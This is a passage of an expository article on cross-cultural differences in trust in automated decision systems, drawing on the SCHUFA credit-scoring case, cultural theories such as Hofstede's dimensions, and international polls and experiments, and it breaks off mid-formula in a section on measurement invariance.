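# Cross-cultural variation in what earns trust in automated decision systems

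## What it means to earn trust in an automated decision system

An automated decision system is software that makes or recommends decisions about people. Banks use such systems to score loan applicants, hospitals to assess scans, and welfare offices to check who qualifies for benefits. Pollsters have found large differences between countries in how much people trust this kind of software. People in different countries may also want different things before they trust it, such as reasons for the decision or proof that the system is usually right.

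A German credit dispute illustrates what can affect trust in an automated decision system. A lender turned down a woman, identified as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private company that rates consumers' creditworthiness, according to the later ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) in *Case C‑634/21* (2023). SCHUFA computes a score by placing a person in a group of people with similar characteristics and assuming that she will behave as they did. OQ asked to see her data and wanted SCHUFA to erase entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score, which was 85.96 according to the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog (2023), and described its method in broad terms. It refused to reveal which factors it used or how it weighted them, citing trade secrecy. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse then rejected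 OQ's complaint, finding no proof that SCHUFA had broken the German rules on scoring, one of which requires a scientifically recognised statistical method.

Suppose the lender refuses four people. The first wants to know which of her data counted against her and what would have changed the decision. The second does not much care how the score works, but wants to see how often people with his score fail to repay. The third would be satisfied to hear that the commissioner had examined and approved the method. The fourth belongs to a community of recent immigrants and asks whether anyone consulted that community before lenders began to mark people down for a short credit history. If one of these demands is common in one country and rare in another, a company that offers the same assurances everywhere will satisfy some people but not others.

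### Trust, reliance, acceptance and trustworthiness

Much of the research starts from a definition in *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that applied work on trust between people to machines. The review defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The agent can be a machine or another human. Both conditions matter because someone who can easily check every answer, or who loses nothing by a wrong one, has little need to trust.

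Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output, with or without trusting it. Lee and See describe trust as part of a sequence from social psychology, in which beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to an action if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent the action, as when an operator trusts a device and means to use it but has no time to switch it on.

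Acceptance is the willingness to go along with the use of a system, on oneself or on others. It needs a separate term from reliance because the early research dealt with pilots and plant operators, who choose whether to rely on a machine. A loan applicant has no such choice, because the loan officer is the one who relies on the score. The applicant can only accept or contest it.

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a paper on explainable AI, treats trust as a user's state of mind and trustworthiness as a matter of the system's properties, such as competence and reliability.

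Trust, reliance, acceptance and trustworthiness can each occur without the others, even at a single bank. A customer shows only trust if she believes the bank's poor scoring software would serve her well, but has never acted on a score and thinks lenders should meet applicants in person. A loan officer with a long queue shows only reliance by following the same software's scores while thinking them worthless and wishing the bank would drop them. An applicant shows only acceptance if he lets the bank score him because every bank does, but has no faith in the result and no decision to make himself. If the bank bought an excellent replacement that staff refused to use and customers distrusted and opposed, the new system would be trustworthy but not trusted, relied on or accepted.

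People sometimes rely on sources they distrust and avoid ones they trust. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight computer science graduate students, who trusted their teaching assistants but avoided them for fear of looking incompetent. The same students distrusted AI answers but used them heavily. One called AI terrible at maths but still turned to it when stuck at two in the morning. Eight interviews can show that this happens, but not how common it is. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (Lai, Ran and colleagues, 2026) lists other reasons for using a technology that have little to do with trust, including convenience, an employer's orders and the lack of an alternative. People can also accept a technology without trusting it. In a June 2026 poll of 2,055 UK adults, reported in King's College London's *Over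 40% of people are limiting AI use*, 70% thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid AI even if they wanted to. Heavy use of a system in a country is therefore weak evidence that people there trust it.

### Calibrated trust

People can trust an automated system too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators, by contrast, rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See use both cases to introduce calibration, the match between a person's trust and what a system can do. Trust that exceeds the system's capability (overtrust) leads people to misuse it, and trust that falls short (distrust) leads them to leave a useful system idle.

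Trust that is right on average can still be wrong for particular groups. Suppose a credit score predicts well for people with long credit histories and badly for newcomers. A loan officer who trusts it moderately for everybody has roughly the right amount of trust overall, but too little for the first group and too much for the second. Lee and See describe two further properties that would help here. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability, and specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions and situations or to the system as a whole.

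*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes trust as warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Researchers usually test this by making a system better or worse and watching whether people's reliance changes to match, though the test is imperfect because reliance is only a stand-in for trust. A government seal can raise trust without meeting this condition. If it raises trust by the same amount in a good system and a bad one, it leaves users of the bad system worse off, so finding out what earns trust in a country does not settle whether anyone should supply it.

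### Four sources of trust

A source of trust is anything that raises trust. Four of them correspond to the demands of the four loan applicants.

An explanation is information about how a system works or how it reached a particular decision. The CJEU considered what European law requires of one in *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a case in which an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer must be able to understand which personal data were used in the decision and how, and that handing over the algorithm would not be enough. It added that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result.

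A track record is evidence of how often a system has been right, whether a person has seen it first hand or read about it. Authority endorsement is approval or sponsorship by a government, an expert body, an employer or another institution. It lets people rely on the institution's judgment, much as training and regulation lead them to trust engineers they have never met. Community consent is a group's agreement, given through its own procedures, such as a vote of a tribal council or a village assembly. It differs from individual consent, such as ticking a box on a loan form, and a community may refuse what most of its members have individually accepted.

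Lee and See sort the grounds of trust differently, into performance (what a system does), process (how it works) and purpose (why somebody built it). A track record is evidence of performance, and an explanation is evidence of process. Endorsement and consent probably bear most on purpose, since they give people some reason to think the system serves their interests. Trust with several grounds tends to be more robust than trust with one, according to the studies of human relationships that Lee and See reviewed.

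Some sources of trust are helpful but not required, while others are requirements, meaning that people withhold trust or refuse the system without them, however good it is otherwise. Survey questions often don't distinguish between the two. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) reports answers from 3,513 UK residents in late 2024. Asked what would make them more comfortable with AI, 72% picked laws and regulations, 65% a procedure for appealing against decisions, and 61% information on how a system had decided about them. These answers show what helps, but not what people require. When a separate question set explanation against accuracy, 62% thought that an explanation should always accompany a decision, and only 8% thought accuracy more important. That sounds like a requirement, but someone who gives that answer may still accept a loan offer that comes without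 an explanation. A source is shown to be a requirement only when people refuse a system that lacks it, or when their trust stays low until it is provided.

A candidate source of trust does not always increase it. SCHUFA has since introduced a new score of 100 to 999 points, based on twelve published criteria, which it describes as completely transparent and which people can add up for themselves. The federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv) then collected complaints made to its members' advice centres between March and May 2026. In its *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), people object to losing points for moving house or switching to a cheaper provider, and one asks what a flat has to do with finances. Others still could not work out why their score had dropped. The federation chose especially striking cases and warns that they do not show how common such complaints are. But they make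 it plausible that an explanation can reduce trust in a system by showing people a rule they think is unfair.

### Level and effect

Comparisons between countries run into trouble over a distinction that a short formula makes clear. Write the average trust in a system in country c as

T = a_c + b_c × S

where S is 1 if a source of trust, such as an explanation, is present and 0 if it is absent. The term a_c is the level of trust without the source. The term b_c is the effect of the source, meaning the amount by which trust changes when someone adds it. If two countries differ in a_c, one of them is more trusting to begin with. Only a difference in b_c means that the source matters more in one place than in the other.

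Here is an example with invented numbers, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| | Trust without an explanation (a_c) | Trust with an explanation | Effect (b_c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Country B | 60 | 65 | 5 |

People in country B trust the system more in both columns, but the explanation raises trust four times as much in country A. A pollster who asked only about unexplained systems would find a 20-point gap between the countries, and one who asked only about explained systems would find a 5-point gap. Neither could calculate the last column, which requires both measurements in both countries. *The Effect of Culture on Trust in Automation*, by Chien, Lewis and colleagues, reports an experiment in the United States, Taiwan and Turkey that used the same distinction to test whether effects known from Western samples "vary in baseline or magnitude" elsewhere.

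Even a real difference in the last column needs careful interpretation, because people in some places may use a rating scale differently. If everyone in country B adds ten points out of politeness, the ten points appear both with and without the explanation and cancel out of b_c. But if people in country B avoid the ends of the scale and use only a quarter of the range that people in country A use, b_c shrinks too, and effects of 20 and 5 could reflect the same change of mind. Researchers therefore check for measurement invariance, which means that a questionnaire measures the same thing on the same scale in every group.

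An unmet requirement can hide the effects of other factors. Suppose a community will not trust any system it has not consented to. An experimenter who adds an explanation without obtaining consent will measure a b_c of zero and may conclude that explanations do not matter there, when they might matter a great deal once people have consented. Averages can also hide requirements. An average effect of 20 points might mean that everyone's trust rose by 20 points, or that a fifth of people went from no trust to complete trust while the rest did not change.

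### Countries and cultures

The letter c stands for a country rather than a culture because researchers usually recruit people by country. Lee and See define culture as norms and expectations that come from shared education and experience, and apply the word to groups of workers as well as nations. In one study they cite, pilots, who were used to automation, trusted and relied on it more than students did.

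Attitudes can differ widely within a single country, which a national average would hide. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, 39% of the UK public were concerned about facial recognition in policing, compared with 57% of Black people and 52% of Asian people. Views on explanations also differed by age. People aged 55 and over most often said that humans should always make the decisions and be able to explain them, while people under 35 leaned towards sometimes giving an explanation, even if that made decisions somewhat less accurate.

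Countries also differ in more than culture. A German who demands reasons for a credit score may expect them because the law entitles people to them. Wealth, the past conduct of banks and familiarity with software could have similar effects. Experimenters can measure the effect of an explanation within each country by randomly assigning who sees one. But because they can't randomly assign people to grow up in a particular country, a difference in that effect between two countries could have cultural or other causes. A country's average also may not apply to any given person in it.

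### Surveys, experiments and who takes part

An ordinary survey of one system measures a level. To measure an effect, researchers need an experiment, and three kinds recur in this field.

In a vignette experiment, people read a short description of a situation, such as a bank rejecting a loan application, and then rate their trust. The researcher gives a randomly chosen half of the readers the reasons for the decision, and the difference in trust between the two halves estimates b_c. The method is inexpensive and easy to repeat in different countries, but the decision is hypothetical and has no consequences for the readers.

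In a conjoint experiment, people choose between options, or rate them, while many features vary at random at once, such as who made the system, how accurate it is and whether a regulator has approved it. The UK government's *Public attitudes to data and AI* used a simpler task, in which people picked between two uses of AI. The use itself generally swayed them more than the risks or benefits attached to it, and they disliked software that assesses whether someone will fail to repay a loan. Leeper, Hobolt and Tilley (2020), in *Measuring Subgroup Preferences in Conjoint Experiments*, describe the usual result of a conjoint experiment as the amount by which a feature raises or lowers support relative to a baseline, averaged over all the other features. They warn that a larger effect in one group does not show that the group likes the feature more. In the invented ratings above, country B rates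 explained systems higher than country A does, at 65 against 60, even though explanation has an effect of only 5 there, against 20 in country A.

In the trust game, one player receives a sum of money and decides how much to pass to a second player. The experimenter multiplies the amount passed, usually by three, and the second player decides how much to return. When a computer program plays the second role, the amount people pass shows how much they will risk on its choices. Passing money is a behaviour, so it is closer to reliance than to trust, and a taste for risk can also increase the amount.

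Few experiments can compare effects across countries. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 publications on public attitudes to AI. Nearly 60% relied on surveys and 12.4% on survey experiments. Only 10.4% compared several countries, so at most about 26 could have been comparative experiments. The United States alone accounted for 28.3% of the publications. Psychologists call the populations that dominate their research WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). Questionnaires show the same bias. Chien and colleagues found that the three best-validated questionnaires on trust in automation came from mostly American samples, and wrote a new one in English, Chinese and Turkish before running their experiment.

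## What theories of culture predict

Researchers can easily explain a difference between two countries after the fact. If a ministry's approval changed how much Turkish participants trusted a credit score, a researcher could attribute an increase to respect for authority or a decrease to suspicion of officials. A theory of culture is useful only if it predicts in advance which result to expect and where. It must predict the effect of each of the four sources of trust, not just the level of trust.

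### Hofstede's dimensions

Most predictions start from the work of Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist who scored national cultures on a handful of scales. Three of the scales recur in research on automation. Power distance is how far people in a society accept that power is distributed unequally. Individualism is how far people look after only themselves and their immediate families. At the other end of the same scale, collectivism, people belong from birth to close groups that protect them in return for loyalty. Uncertainty avoidance is how far people feel threatened by unknown or ambiguous situations. Chien and colleagues chose the United States, Taiwan and Turkey for their experiment partly because Hofstede's scores for them differ:

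| | Power distance | Individualism | Uncertainty avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 40 | 91 | 46 |
| Taiwan | 58 | 17 | 69 |
| Turkey | 66 | 37 | 85 |

Their text places Taiwan in the middle on all three scales, but its individualism score is the lowest.

In cultures with high power distance, junior people are used to following instructions from senior ones. Chien and colleagues suggest that people in these cultures may see software as another authority and trust its advice quickly. By the same reasoning, a regulator's approval of a credit score should raise trust most in Turkey, less in Taiwan and least in the United States. The prediction is wrong if approval raises trust as much among Americans as among Turks.

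People who avoid uncertainty look for clear instructions and predictable events, so explanations and a good track record should both count most in Turkey and least in the United States. For explanations, however, power distance predicts the opposite. *Moderated trust* (Walczuch and Lundgren, 2003), a study of online shopping, notes that people in low-power-distance countries may demand justification for inequalities in power. A lender exercises power over an applicant by turning her down, so Americans should want reasons more than Turks do. Because Turkey scores highest on both scales, an experiment on explanations would fit one scale whichever way it came out, so researchers have to say in advance which scale should dominate.

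The clearest prediction about individualism concerns how trust changes after a system fails. Chien and colleagues cite research in which people in a collectivist society lost more trust after a violation by a member of their own group than after one by an outsider. If they see a helpful system as something like a group member, they should come to trust it quickly but be slow to trust it again after an error. An early error should then reduce trust for longer in Taiwan than in the United States. The prediction would be refuted if trust recovered equally quickly in both places.

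### The dispute over the scores

Hofstede's original scores came from questionnaires that IBM gave its employees around 1970. In a 2002 critique, the management scholar Brendan McSweeney objected that the staff of one company cannot represent a nation and that some of the national samples were very small. He also argued that Hofstede had assumed that national cultures are uniform instead of showing it. Hofstede replied that he needed matched samples, not representative ones. He reasoned that people who do similar jobs for the same employer differ mainly in nationality, so nationality most likely explains differences in their answers. He added that his scores correlate with many measures from other sources.

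Later work has supported some scales better than others. A 2002 review by Daphna Oyserman and colleagues found European Americans no less collectivist than Japanese or Koreans, which is hard to reconcile with a single scale that places the United States near the individualist end. In *Drivers of Trust in Relational Service Exchange*, Schumann, Wangenheim and colleagues surveyed business students in eleven countries about their values and their banks, and analysed answers from 1,910 lifelong residents of those countries. The students' average scores correlated with Hofstede's for power distance (0.73) and individualism (0.65), but not significantly for uncertainty avoidance. American students had the second-highest average for uncertainty avoidance, although Hofstede puts their country well below Taiwan and Turkey. Eleven countries are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, and business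 students may differ from their compatriots. But most experiments on trust in automation also recruit students, and Hofstede's uncertainty avoidance scores may not describe them.

### Dignity, face and honour

Leung and Cohen (2011), in *Within- and between-culture variation*, classified cultures by what their members think a person's worth depends on. In dignity cultures, common in Western Europe and North America, people judge their worth by their own standards, and others cannot take it away. In face cultures, common in East Asia, worth depends on how others see a person who fills a role in a stable hierarchy. In honour cultures, common in the Middle East, Latin America and the Mediterranean, worth depends on both a person's own judgement and the judgement of others. People must claim and defend their honour, and others can take it away. The classification allows for differences within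 a culture. In Leung and Cohen's two experiments, the type of person most likely to behave with integrity in one culture was the least likely to do so in another.

Chien and colleagues took the United States, Taiwan and Turkey as examples of dignity, face and honour cultures. They argue that people in dignity cultures tend to assume others deserve trust until they prove otherwise, while people in honour cultures tend to trust slowly and have little faith in laws and institutions. Initial trust in automation should therefore be higher in the United States than in Taiwan or Turkey, though this prediction concerns only the level of trust.

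Other predictions do concern the sources of trust. If an organisation encourages its staff to use a system, trust and reliance should be higher in Taiwan than in the other two countries, because face cultures respect hierarchy. As worded, though, this prediction compares levels of trust and reliance, not how much the encouragement raises them. Information about a system's purpose should have its largest effect in Taiwan. In a companion paper on the same three countries, *Influence of Culture, Transparency, Trust, and Degree of Automation on Automation Use*, Chien, Lewis and colleagues predicted that Taiwanese operators would accept recommendations they did not understand if the source seemed authoritative. They expected Turkish operators to be the least willing to comply with a system that hid its workings. An explanation should therefore matter most in Turkey and least in Taiwan, and the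 reverse order would refute the theory.

Predictions about how trust recovers after a failure are harder to test, because Chien and colleagues argue for opposite outcomes. They write that high power distance makes people slow to restore trust after a violation. But they also predict that Taiwanese operators will recover trust fastest, reasoning that high power distance leads them to treat the system as an authority. This second prediction also conflicts with the one based on collectivism.

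### Five ways of forming trust

Doney, Cannon and Mullen (1998), in *Understanding the influence of national culture on the development of trust*, proposed that people come to trust business partners through five processes, and that a society's norms and values influence which ones they use. Applied to a lender, the processes work like this:

- In the calculative process, a borrower works out whether the lender would lose more than it gained by cheating, for example because it would face a large fine.
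- In the prediction process, she uses the lender's past behaviour to forecast what it will do next.
- In the capability process, she judges whether it is able to do what it promises.
- In the intentionality process, she judges its motives from its words and actions.
- In the transference process, she extends to the lender the trust she already has in someone who vouches for it.

Several of these correspond to the four sources. In *An analysis of the significance of trust and trust-developing drivers*, Sturman and Hanmer-Lloyd link prediction to a track record and transference to reputation. A track record is also evidence of capability. An endorsement works by transference, and also by calculation if the endorser can punish. An explanation can help people predict a system's behaviour, and a community's consent is some evidence of good intentions.

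According to Walczuch and Lundgren, the theory implies that people in cultures with high power distance and uncertainty avoidance rely more on prediction and capability, so a track record should matter more in Turkey than in the United States. Transference should be weaker where power distance is high, because people there see others as a threat and have less faith in institutions, so an endorsement should count for less in Turkey. If unequal power instead makes people respect the powerful and defer to them, an endorsement should count for more there.

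Walczuch and Lundgren tested the theory on 148 American and 200 Italian students, after reversing two of its predictions about uncertainty avoidance. Their reasons for doing so seem about as plausible as the original ones. The results supported three of their ten hypotheses. Italians who thought online retailers were large, and so had more to lose by cheating, were more trusting, while Americans who thought so were less trusting. Word of mouth affected trust more among the Americans, though the difference was significant only at the 10% level. The survey measured perceived size with a single question, and Italy's power distance score is only ten points above the American one. Italy also scores higher on uncertainty avoidance, so the comparison cannot show which of the two scales was responsible.

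The result for word of mouth may not extend to official approval. In *Self-Perception-Based Versus Transference-Based Trust Determinants in Computer-Mediated Transactions*, Kim found that third-party seals and referrals were more closely linked to trust in a collectivist culture with strong uncertainty avoidance. This fits the theory's claim that uncertainty avoidance strengthens transference.

If every cultural dimension can affect every process, the theory will often make contradictory predictions. Schumann and colleagues tried to avoid this by tying each of four beliefs about a bank to a single dimension. As they predicted, students' trust depended more on the bank's predictability where uncertainty avoidance was high, and more on its integrity where power distance was high. They also expected belief in the bank's ability, the closest of the four to a track record, to matter more in individualist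 countries, but the difference was not statistically significant. All of these results are associations among existing customers, so they do not show what would happen if a bank supplied new evidence of its ability or honesty.

Countries that researchers class as culturally similar may also differ in what earns trust. Turkey and China, for example, are both classed as collectivist and high in power distance. In *Antecedents of Trust across Foci*, Wasti, Tan and Erdil interviewed 30 employees in each country about events that had led them to trust a colleague. The colleague's ability to do the work came up in 26% of the 27 Chinese events and 6% of the 34 Turkish ones. Because the samples are small and the study covered trust in colleagues rather than software, the gap is only a reason to be cautious about treating collectivist countries as a single group.

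### Institutions in place of trust

Toshio Yamagishi, a Japanese social psychologist, argued that people can cooperate without trusting each other if institutions monitor them and punish rule-breakers. A villager can safely lend money to a neighbour, whatever he thinks of the neighbour's character, if the whole village would shun a defaulter. Chien and colleagues apply the argument to face cultures, where the family, the community or the state does the monitoring.

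The argument implies that supervision can raise acceptance of automated decisions without raising trust in them. Suppose a regulator announces that it will inspect a credit-scoring system and fine the lender for errors. In a society that relies on such monitoring, applicants should become more willing to let the lender score them, while their opinion of the software changes little. If trust rises as much as acceptance, the prediction is wrong. A regulator that can issue fines should also have more effect than an equally respected scientific body that cannot. If people were simply deferring to authority, there would be no reason to expect this difference.

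The argument's implications for people's own vigilance are less clear. Chien and colleagues used it to predict that Taiwanese operators would check a system's advice more often than Americans would. But people whose institutions do the checking might just as easily leave it to them.

### Predictions for the four sources

The table compares the theories, which are mostly about trust between people or firms. Many of the entries are therefore inferences, especially those for community consent.

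| Source | Hofstede's scales | Dignity, face and honour | Doney and colleagues | Yamagishi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | More where uncertainty avoidance is high, less where power distance is high | Most in honour cultures, least in face cultures | More where power distance and uncertainty avoidance are high | Less where institutions monitor and punish |
| Track record | More where uncertainty avoidance is high | Failures do the most lasting damage in honour cultures and the least in face cultures | More where power distance and uncertainty avoidance are high | Less where institutions monitor and punish |
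| Authority endorsement | More where power distance is high | Most in face cultures | Less where power distance is high, more where uncertainty avoidance is high | More where people rely on monitoring, if the endorser can punish |
| Community consent | More where individualism is low, less where power distance is high | No clear prediction | More where power distance and individualism are low | More where the community can monitor the operator and punish it |

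Endorsement provides the sharpest test of these theories because they predict its largest effect on trust in different countries. If power distance means deference, the effect should be largest in Turkey. If it means fear of the powerful, as Doney and colleagues interpret it, the power distance scale alone predicts the largest effect in the United States. The theory of dignity, face and honour predicts the largest effect in Taiwan. An experiment that added the same endorsement in all three countries would count against at least two of these predictions.

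### The institutional account

All of these theories except Yamagishi's explain differences between countries mainly by values and norms. A rival account explains them by people's circumstances, such as the institutions they live under, their income, their experience of the technology and how officials have treated them. If this account is right, a Turk and an American with similar past dealings with banks, computers and civil servants would respond in much the same way to an explanation or a seal of approval.

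Some of the evidence for cultural theories fits this account at least as well. In the bank survey by Schumann and colleagues, students in richer countries trusted their banks more, while none of the four cultural values predicted the level of trust. Their model did not allow income to change the weight of each belief, so it cannot show whether wealth also explains some of the differences they attribute to culture.

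Experience with the technology could matter as much as income. Among the students whom Walczuch and Lundgren surveyed, 87% of the Americans had bought something online or intended to, against 52% of the Italians. Average trust in online retailers was 3.05 in the United States and 2.54 in Italy. Students with and without such experience differed by nearly as much, at 2.92 and 2.45. Walczuch and Lundgren accept that inexperience might explain part of the lower trust in Italy, but note that distrust might have kept Italians offline. In their companion paper, Chien and colleagues likewise say they cannot rule out differences in computer skills or experience with automation, because their American participants studied information science and the others studied business.

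Cultural and institutional explanations overlap, because descriptions of culture often include institutions. The standard description of a dignity culture includes effective courts, and Chien and colleagues expected Americans to be more trusting because the rule of law protects them. High initial trust among Americans would therefore fit both explanations.

The institutional account makes its own predictions about what earns trust. An endorsement should count most where officials have been competent and honest, regardless of power distance. An explanation should count most where people can use it to contest a decision. Reported accuracy should matter most to people with little experience of similar systems, and community consent where authorities have imposed harmful projects in the past.

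Two experiments could separate the accounts. Researchers could compare endorsements from two agencies of equal rank in the same country, one with a good reputation and one with a bad one. If people defer only to rank, both endorsements should raise trust about equally. Researchers could also give a random half of participants in each country practice with a system before measuring how much an explanation affects trust. If practice closed the gap between countries, unequal experience would be the more likely cause.

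Migrants and legal reforms offer further tests. If people who grew up in Turkey and have lived in Germany for years respond like their German neighbours, their current institutions probably matter more than their upbringing. However, people who choose to emigrate may already differ from those who stay. If the effect of explanations changed suddenly after a country introduced a right of appeal, that would also support the institutional explanation, since shared values rarely change that fast.

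The cultural account would gain support if measured values still predicted the effect of a source among people with similar incomes, experience and institutions. Schumann and colleagues found no significant effects when they replaced the national averages with each student's own values. They took this as a sign that culture belongs to groups, not individuals. But they would have found the same result if the cause were something else that everyone in a country shares, such as its courts or banks.

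## How much people in different countries say they trust AI

Most of the international evidence on trust in AI comes from opinion polls, which measure how much people say they trust it. The newest polls cover dozens of countries and find that trust varies widely among them. However, the questions are mostly about AI in general, and someone who trusts a chatbot to suggest a recipe may not want software to decide on her mortgage application.

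### What the newest polls found

Gallup, an American polling company, is working with Microsoft to survey attitudes to AI in more than 140 countries. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) presents results for the first 37. Gallup questioned about 1,000 people in each country between April and July, according to Begeek's *IA : aux États-Unis, même les usagers quotidiens restent inquiets* (2026). Results for India, Australia and Malaysia are still to come.

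Gallup asked how much people trust AI to give accurate information. In the median country, 36% trusted it fully or to a great extent (Antipov, 2026, *Опрос Gallup показал разрыв между массовым использованием ИИ и страхом*). The share exceeded half only in Israel, Vietnam, China and Nigeria. Power distance does not easily explain this grouping, since Hofstede gave Israel one of the lowest scores in the world and China a high one.

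More people expect AI to be useful than trust its answers. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that in 25 of the 37 countries, most adults who had heard of AI thought it would improve their daily lives. Positive feelings were more common than negative ones everywhere except the United States, Egypt and Palestine. Americans were the most worried, at 74%, and only 36% of them thought AI would mostly help their country, compared with 77% in Singapore.

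An earlier and larger survey, which the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG published in 2025, asked more than 48,000 people in 47 countries whether they were willing to trust AI systems. Overall, 46% said they were. The share was nearly three in five in emerging economies and about two in five in advanced ones.

The polling firm Ipsos asks about feelings instead. Its *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), which covers 32 countries, found a similar regional pattern. People in Asia and Latin America were more likely to think AI has more benefits than drawbacks, and people in Europe and North America were more likely to be nervous about it. Across all the countries, almost as many people were nervous as excited, and many were both, so nervousness is a poor measure of distrust.

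Polls can give different impressions depending on what they ask. A few days before Gallup published its mostly positive results, the Pew Research Center released its own survey of 37 countries. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) describes widespread pessimism about jobs and inequality. The two polls are compatible because a person can find AI useful and still expect it to put other people out of work.

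### What goes with higher trust

Trust in AI rises steeply with use. In the United States, 45% of people who use AI every day trust its accuracy fully or to a great extent, compared with 26% of weekly users, 15% of those who use it less often and 8% of those who have never tried it. The survey cannot show whether using AI builds trust or people who already trust AI are quicker to take it up, according to Pablo Diego-Rosell, the Gallup scientist who wrote up the results (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*).

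Wealth has a less consistent relationship with trust. People in richer countries have generally heard more about AI. In an earlier Pew Research Center survey, around half of adults in Japan, Germany, France and the United States had heard a lot about it, compared with 14% in India and 12% in Kenya. Yet the Melbourne and KPMG survey found less trust in advanced economies. National income cannot fully explain this, because Israel is rich and belongs to Gallup's most trusting group. Gallup writes of a "Paradox of the Worried West", although its first 37 countries do not include France or Germany.

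Confidence in safeguards is a third correlate of trust in AI. In the Melbourne and KPMG survey, people who had received some training in AI, and people who thought existing laws and safeguards were adequate, were more willing to trust it. The same pattern may hold between countries. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 31% of Americans trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed, compared with 81% in Singapore, one of the highest. This fits the institutional account, in which people's trust depends on how well their institutions have treated them. But people who are generally optimistic, or reluctant to criticise anything in front of an interviewer, would also give favourable answers about both AI and its safeguards.

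### Trust in particular decisions

Polls about AI in general don't measure how people feel about its use in particular decisions. Marmolejo-Ramos, Marrone and colleagues (2025), in *Factors influencing trust in algorithmic decision-making*, described twelve uses of algorithms to 1,921 people in 20 countries. Six were low-stakes, such as recommending a restaurant or sorting emails, and six were high-stakes, such as supporting court decisions, choosing job candidates and deciding which patients to treat first. For each use, participants rated from 0 to 5 how likely they were to trust the software regularly and to recommend it.

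The country ranking only partly matched the polls. The researchers compared each country with Armenia, adjusting for age, gender, knowledge of statistics and familiarity with AI. Ratings were significantly lower in Japan (by 0.24 points), the United Kingdom (0.16) and the United States (0.12), which fits the pattern of greater wariness in rich countries. But Vietnam, one of Gallup's four most trusting countries, was 0.14 points below Armenia, slightly lower than the United States. Nigeria was also slightly below Armenia, though neither country's difference from Armenia was statistically significant.

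Part of the mismatch may come from the adjustment for familiarity. Each extra point of self-rated familiarity with AI, on a scale from 0 to 5, went with 0.55 points more trust, which is more than the gap between any two countries in the study. If Vietnamese people trust AI partly because they know it well, comparing equally familiar people removes that part of the difference. The samples are another likely reason, because the researchers recruited through social media and had only 38 participants from Vietnam and 13 from Turkey, compared with 326 from the United States.

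The scenarios also show why a single figure for "trust in AI" can mislead. Participants took a 14-question statistics test, and those with better scores trusted algorithms more when the stakes were low but less when the stakes were high. In the scenarios that described the algorithm's method, the model's estimates for someone with every answer right and someone with none differed by about 0.6 points at both low and high stakes, in opposite directions. A country where many people understand statistics could therefore look trusting in a poll about music recommendations and distrustful in one about courts.

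Even these scenarios cover only one side of a decision. In the hiring example, the participant plays a manager who uses the software to find candidates. Participants' answers show whether they would rely on such a tool, but they might feel differently if it were judging their own application.

### AI compared with friends and strangers

In *Who Gets More Trust—AI or Humans, and Why?*, Zhang, Jing and Gu (2026) asked 289 people in China and 288 in the United States to rate, from 1 to 5, how much they trusted AI and various groups of people. Participants rated AI with a physical body, such as a robot vacuum cleaner or a drone, separately from AI without one, such as a chatbot. The researchers had predicted that Chinese participants would trust physical AI about as much as people they knew, and that Americans would trust it about as much as strangers.

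Both predictions failed. In both countries, people trusted AI less than family and close friends but more than strangers. Chinese participants also trusted AI more than a middle group of ordinary friends and unfamiliar relatives, by 1.04 standard deviations for physical AI and 0.77 for AI without a body. Among Americans, this gap was only 0.21 standard deviations for physical AI and was not significant for AI without a body.

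This method is useful because it compares each participant's trust in AI with their trust in strangers. Someone who tends to give high marks will rate both highly, so the difference between the two stays the same. A poll that asks only about AI can't separate this tendency from trust in AI. The samples limit how widely the result applies, however, because the participants were all volunteers from two online research platforms, aged 18 to 50 and on average in their late twenties.

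### What people have in mind when they hear "AI"

Before its survey, Gallup tested draft questions on 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Interviewers asked them how they understood each question and arrived at an answer. Lau and Nugroho report in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that most participants took AI to mean chatbots, and some in South Africa called all AI "ChatGPT". Participants often left out search tools and the predictive systems that businesses use, a category that includes banks' credit-scoring software.

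This limits what the polls can show about trust in automated decision systems. Most of the 36% who say they trust AI's accuracy are probably thinking of a tool that they can question, correct or close. A loan applicant cannot do any of these things with the system that assesses the application. Diego-Rosell also told Gault that the survey measures only trust in accuracy, and that trust can include beliefs about fairness, privacy and whose interests a system serves. These may matter more than accuracy to someone with a low credit score.

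Gallup first tried an abstract definition of AI, which confused people. It settled on a list of common uses, along with the names of tools that people in each country were likely to know. This makes the question easier to answer, but respondents in two countries may be judging different products. The same product can also perform differently in different languages. If a chatbot makes more mistakes in Chichewa, a language of Malawi, than in English, lower trust among Chichewa speakers would reflect good judgement rather than a more suspicious culture.

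### Measurement invariance

Researchers who want to compare trust between countries usually ask several questions and combine the answers. The comparison is fair only if the questionnaire has measurement invariance, so that equal trust produces equal answers everywhere. A simple model shows what can go wrong. For each question, write a person's answer as

answer = τ + λ × trust

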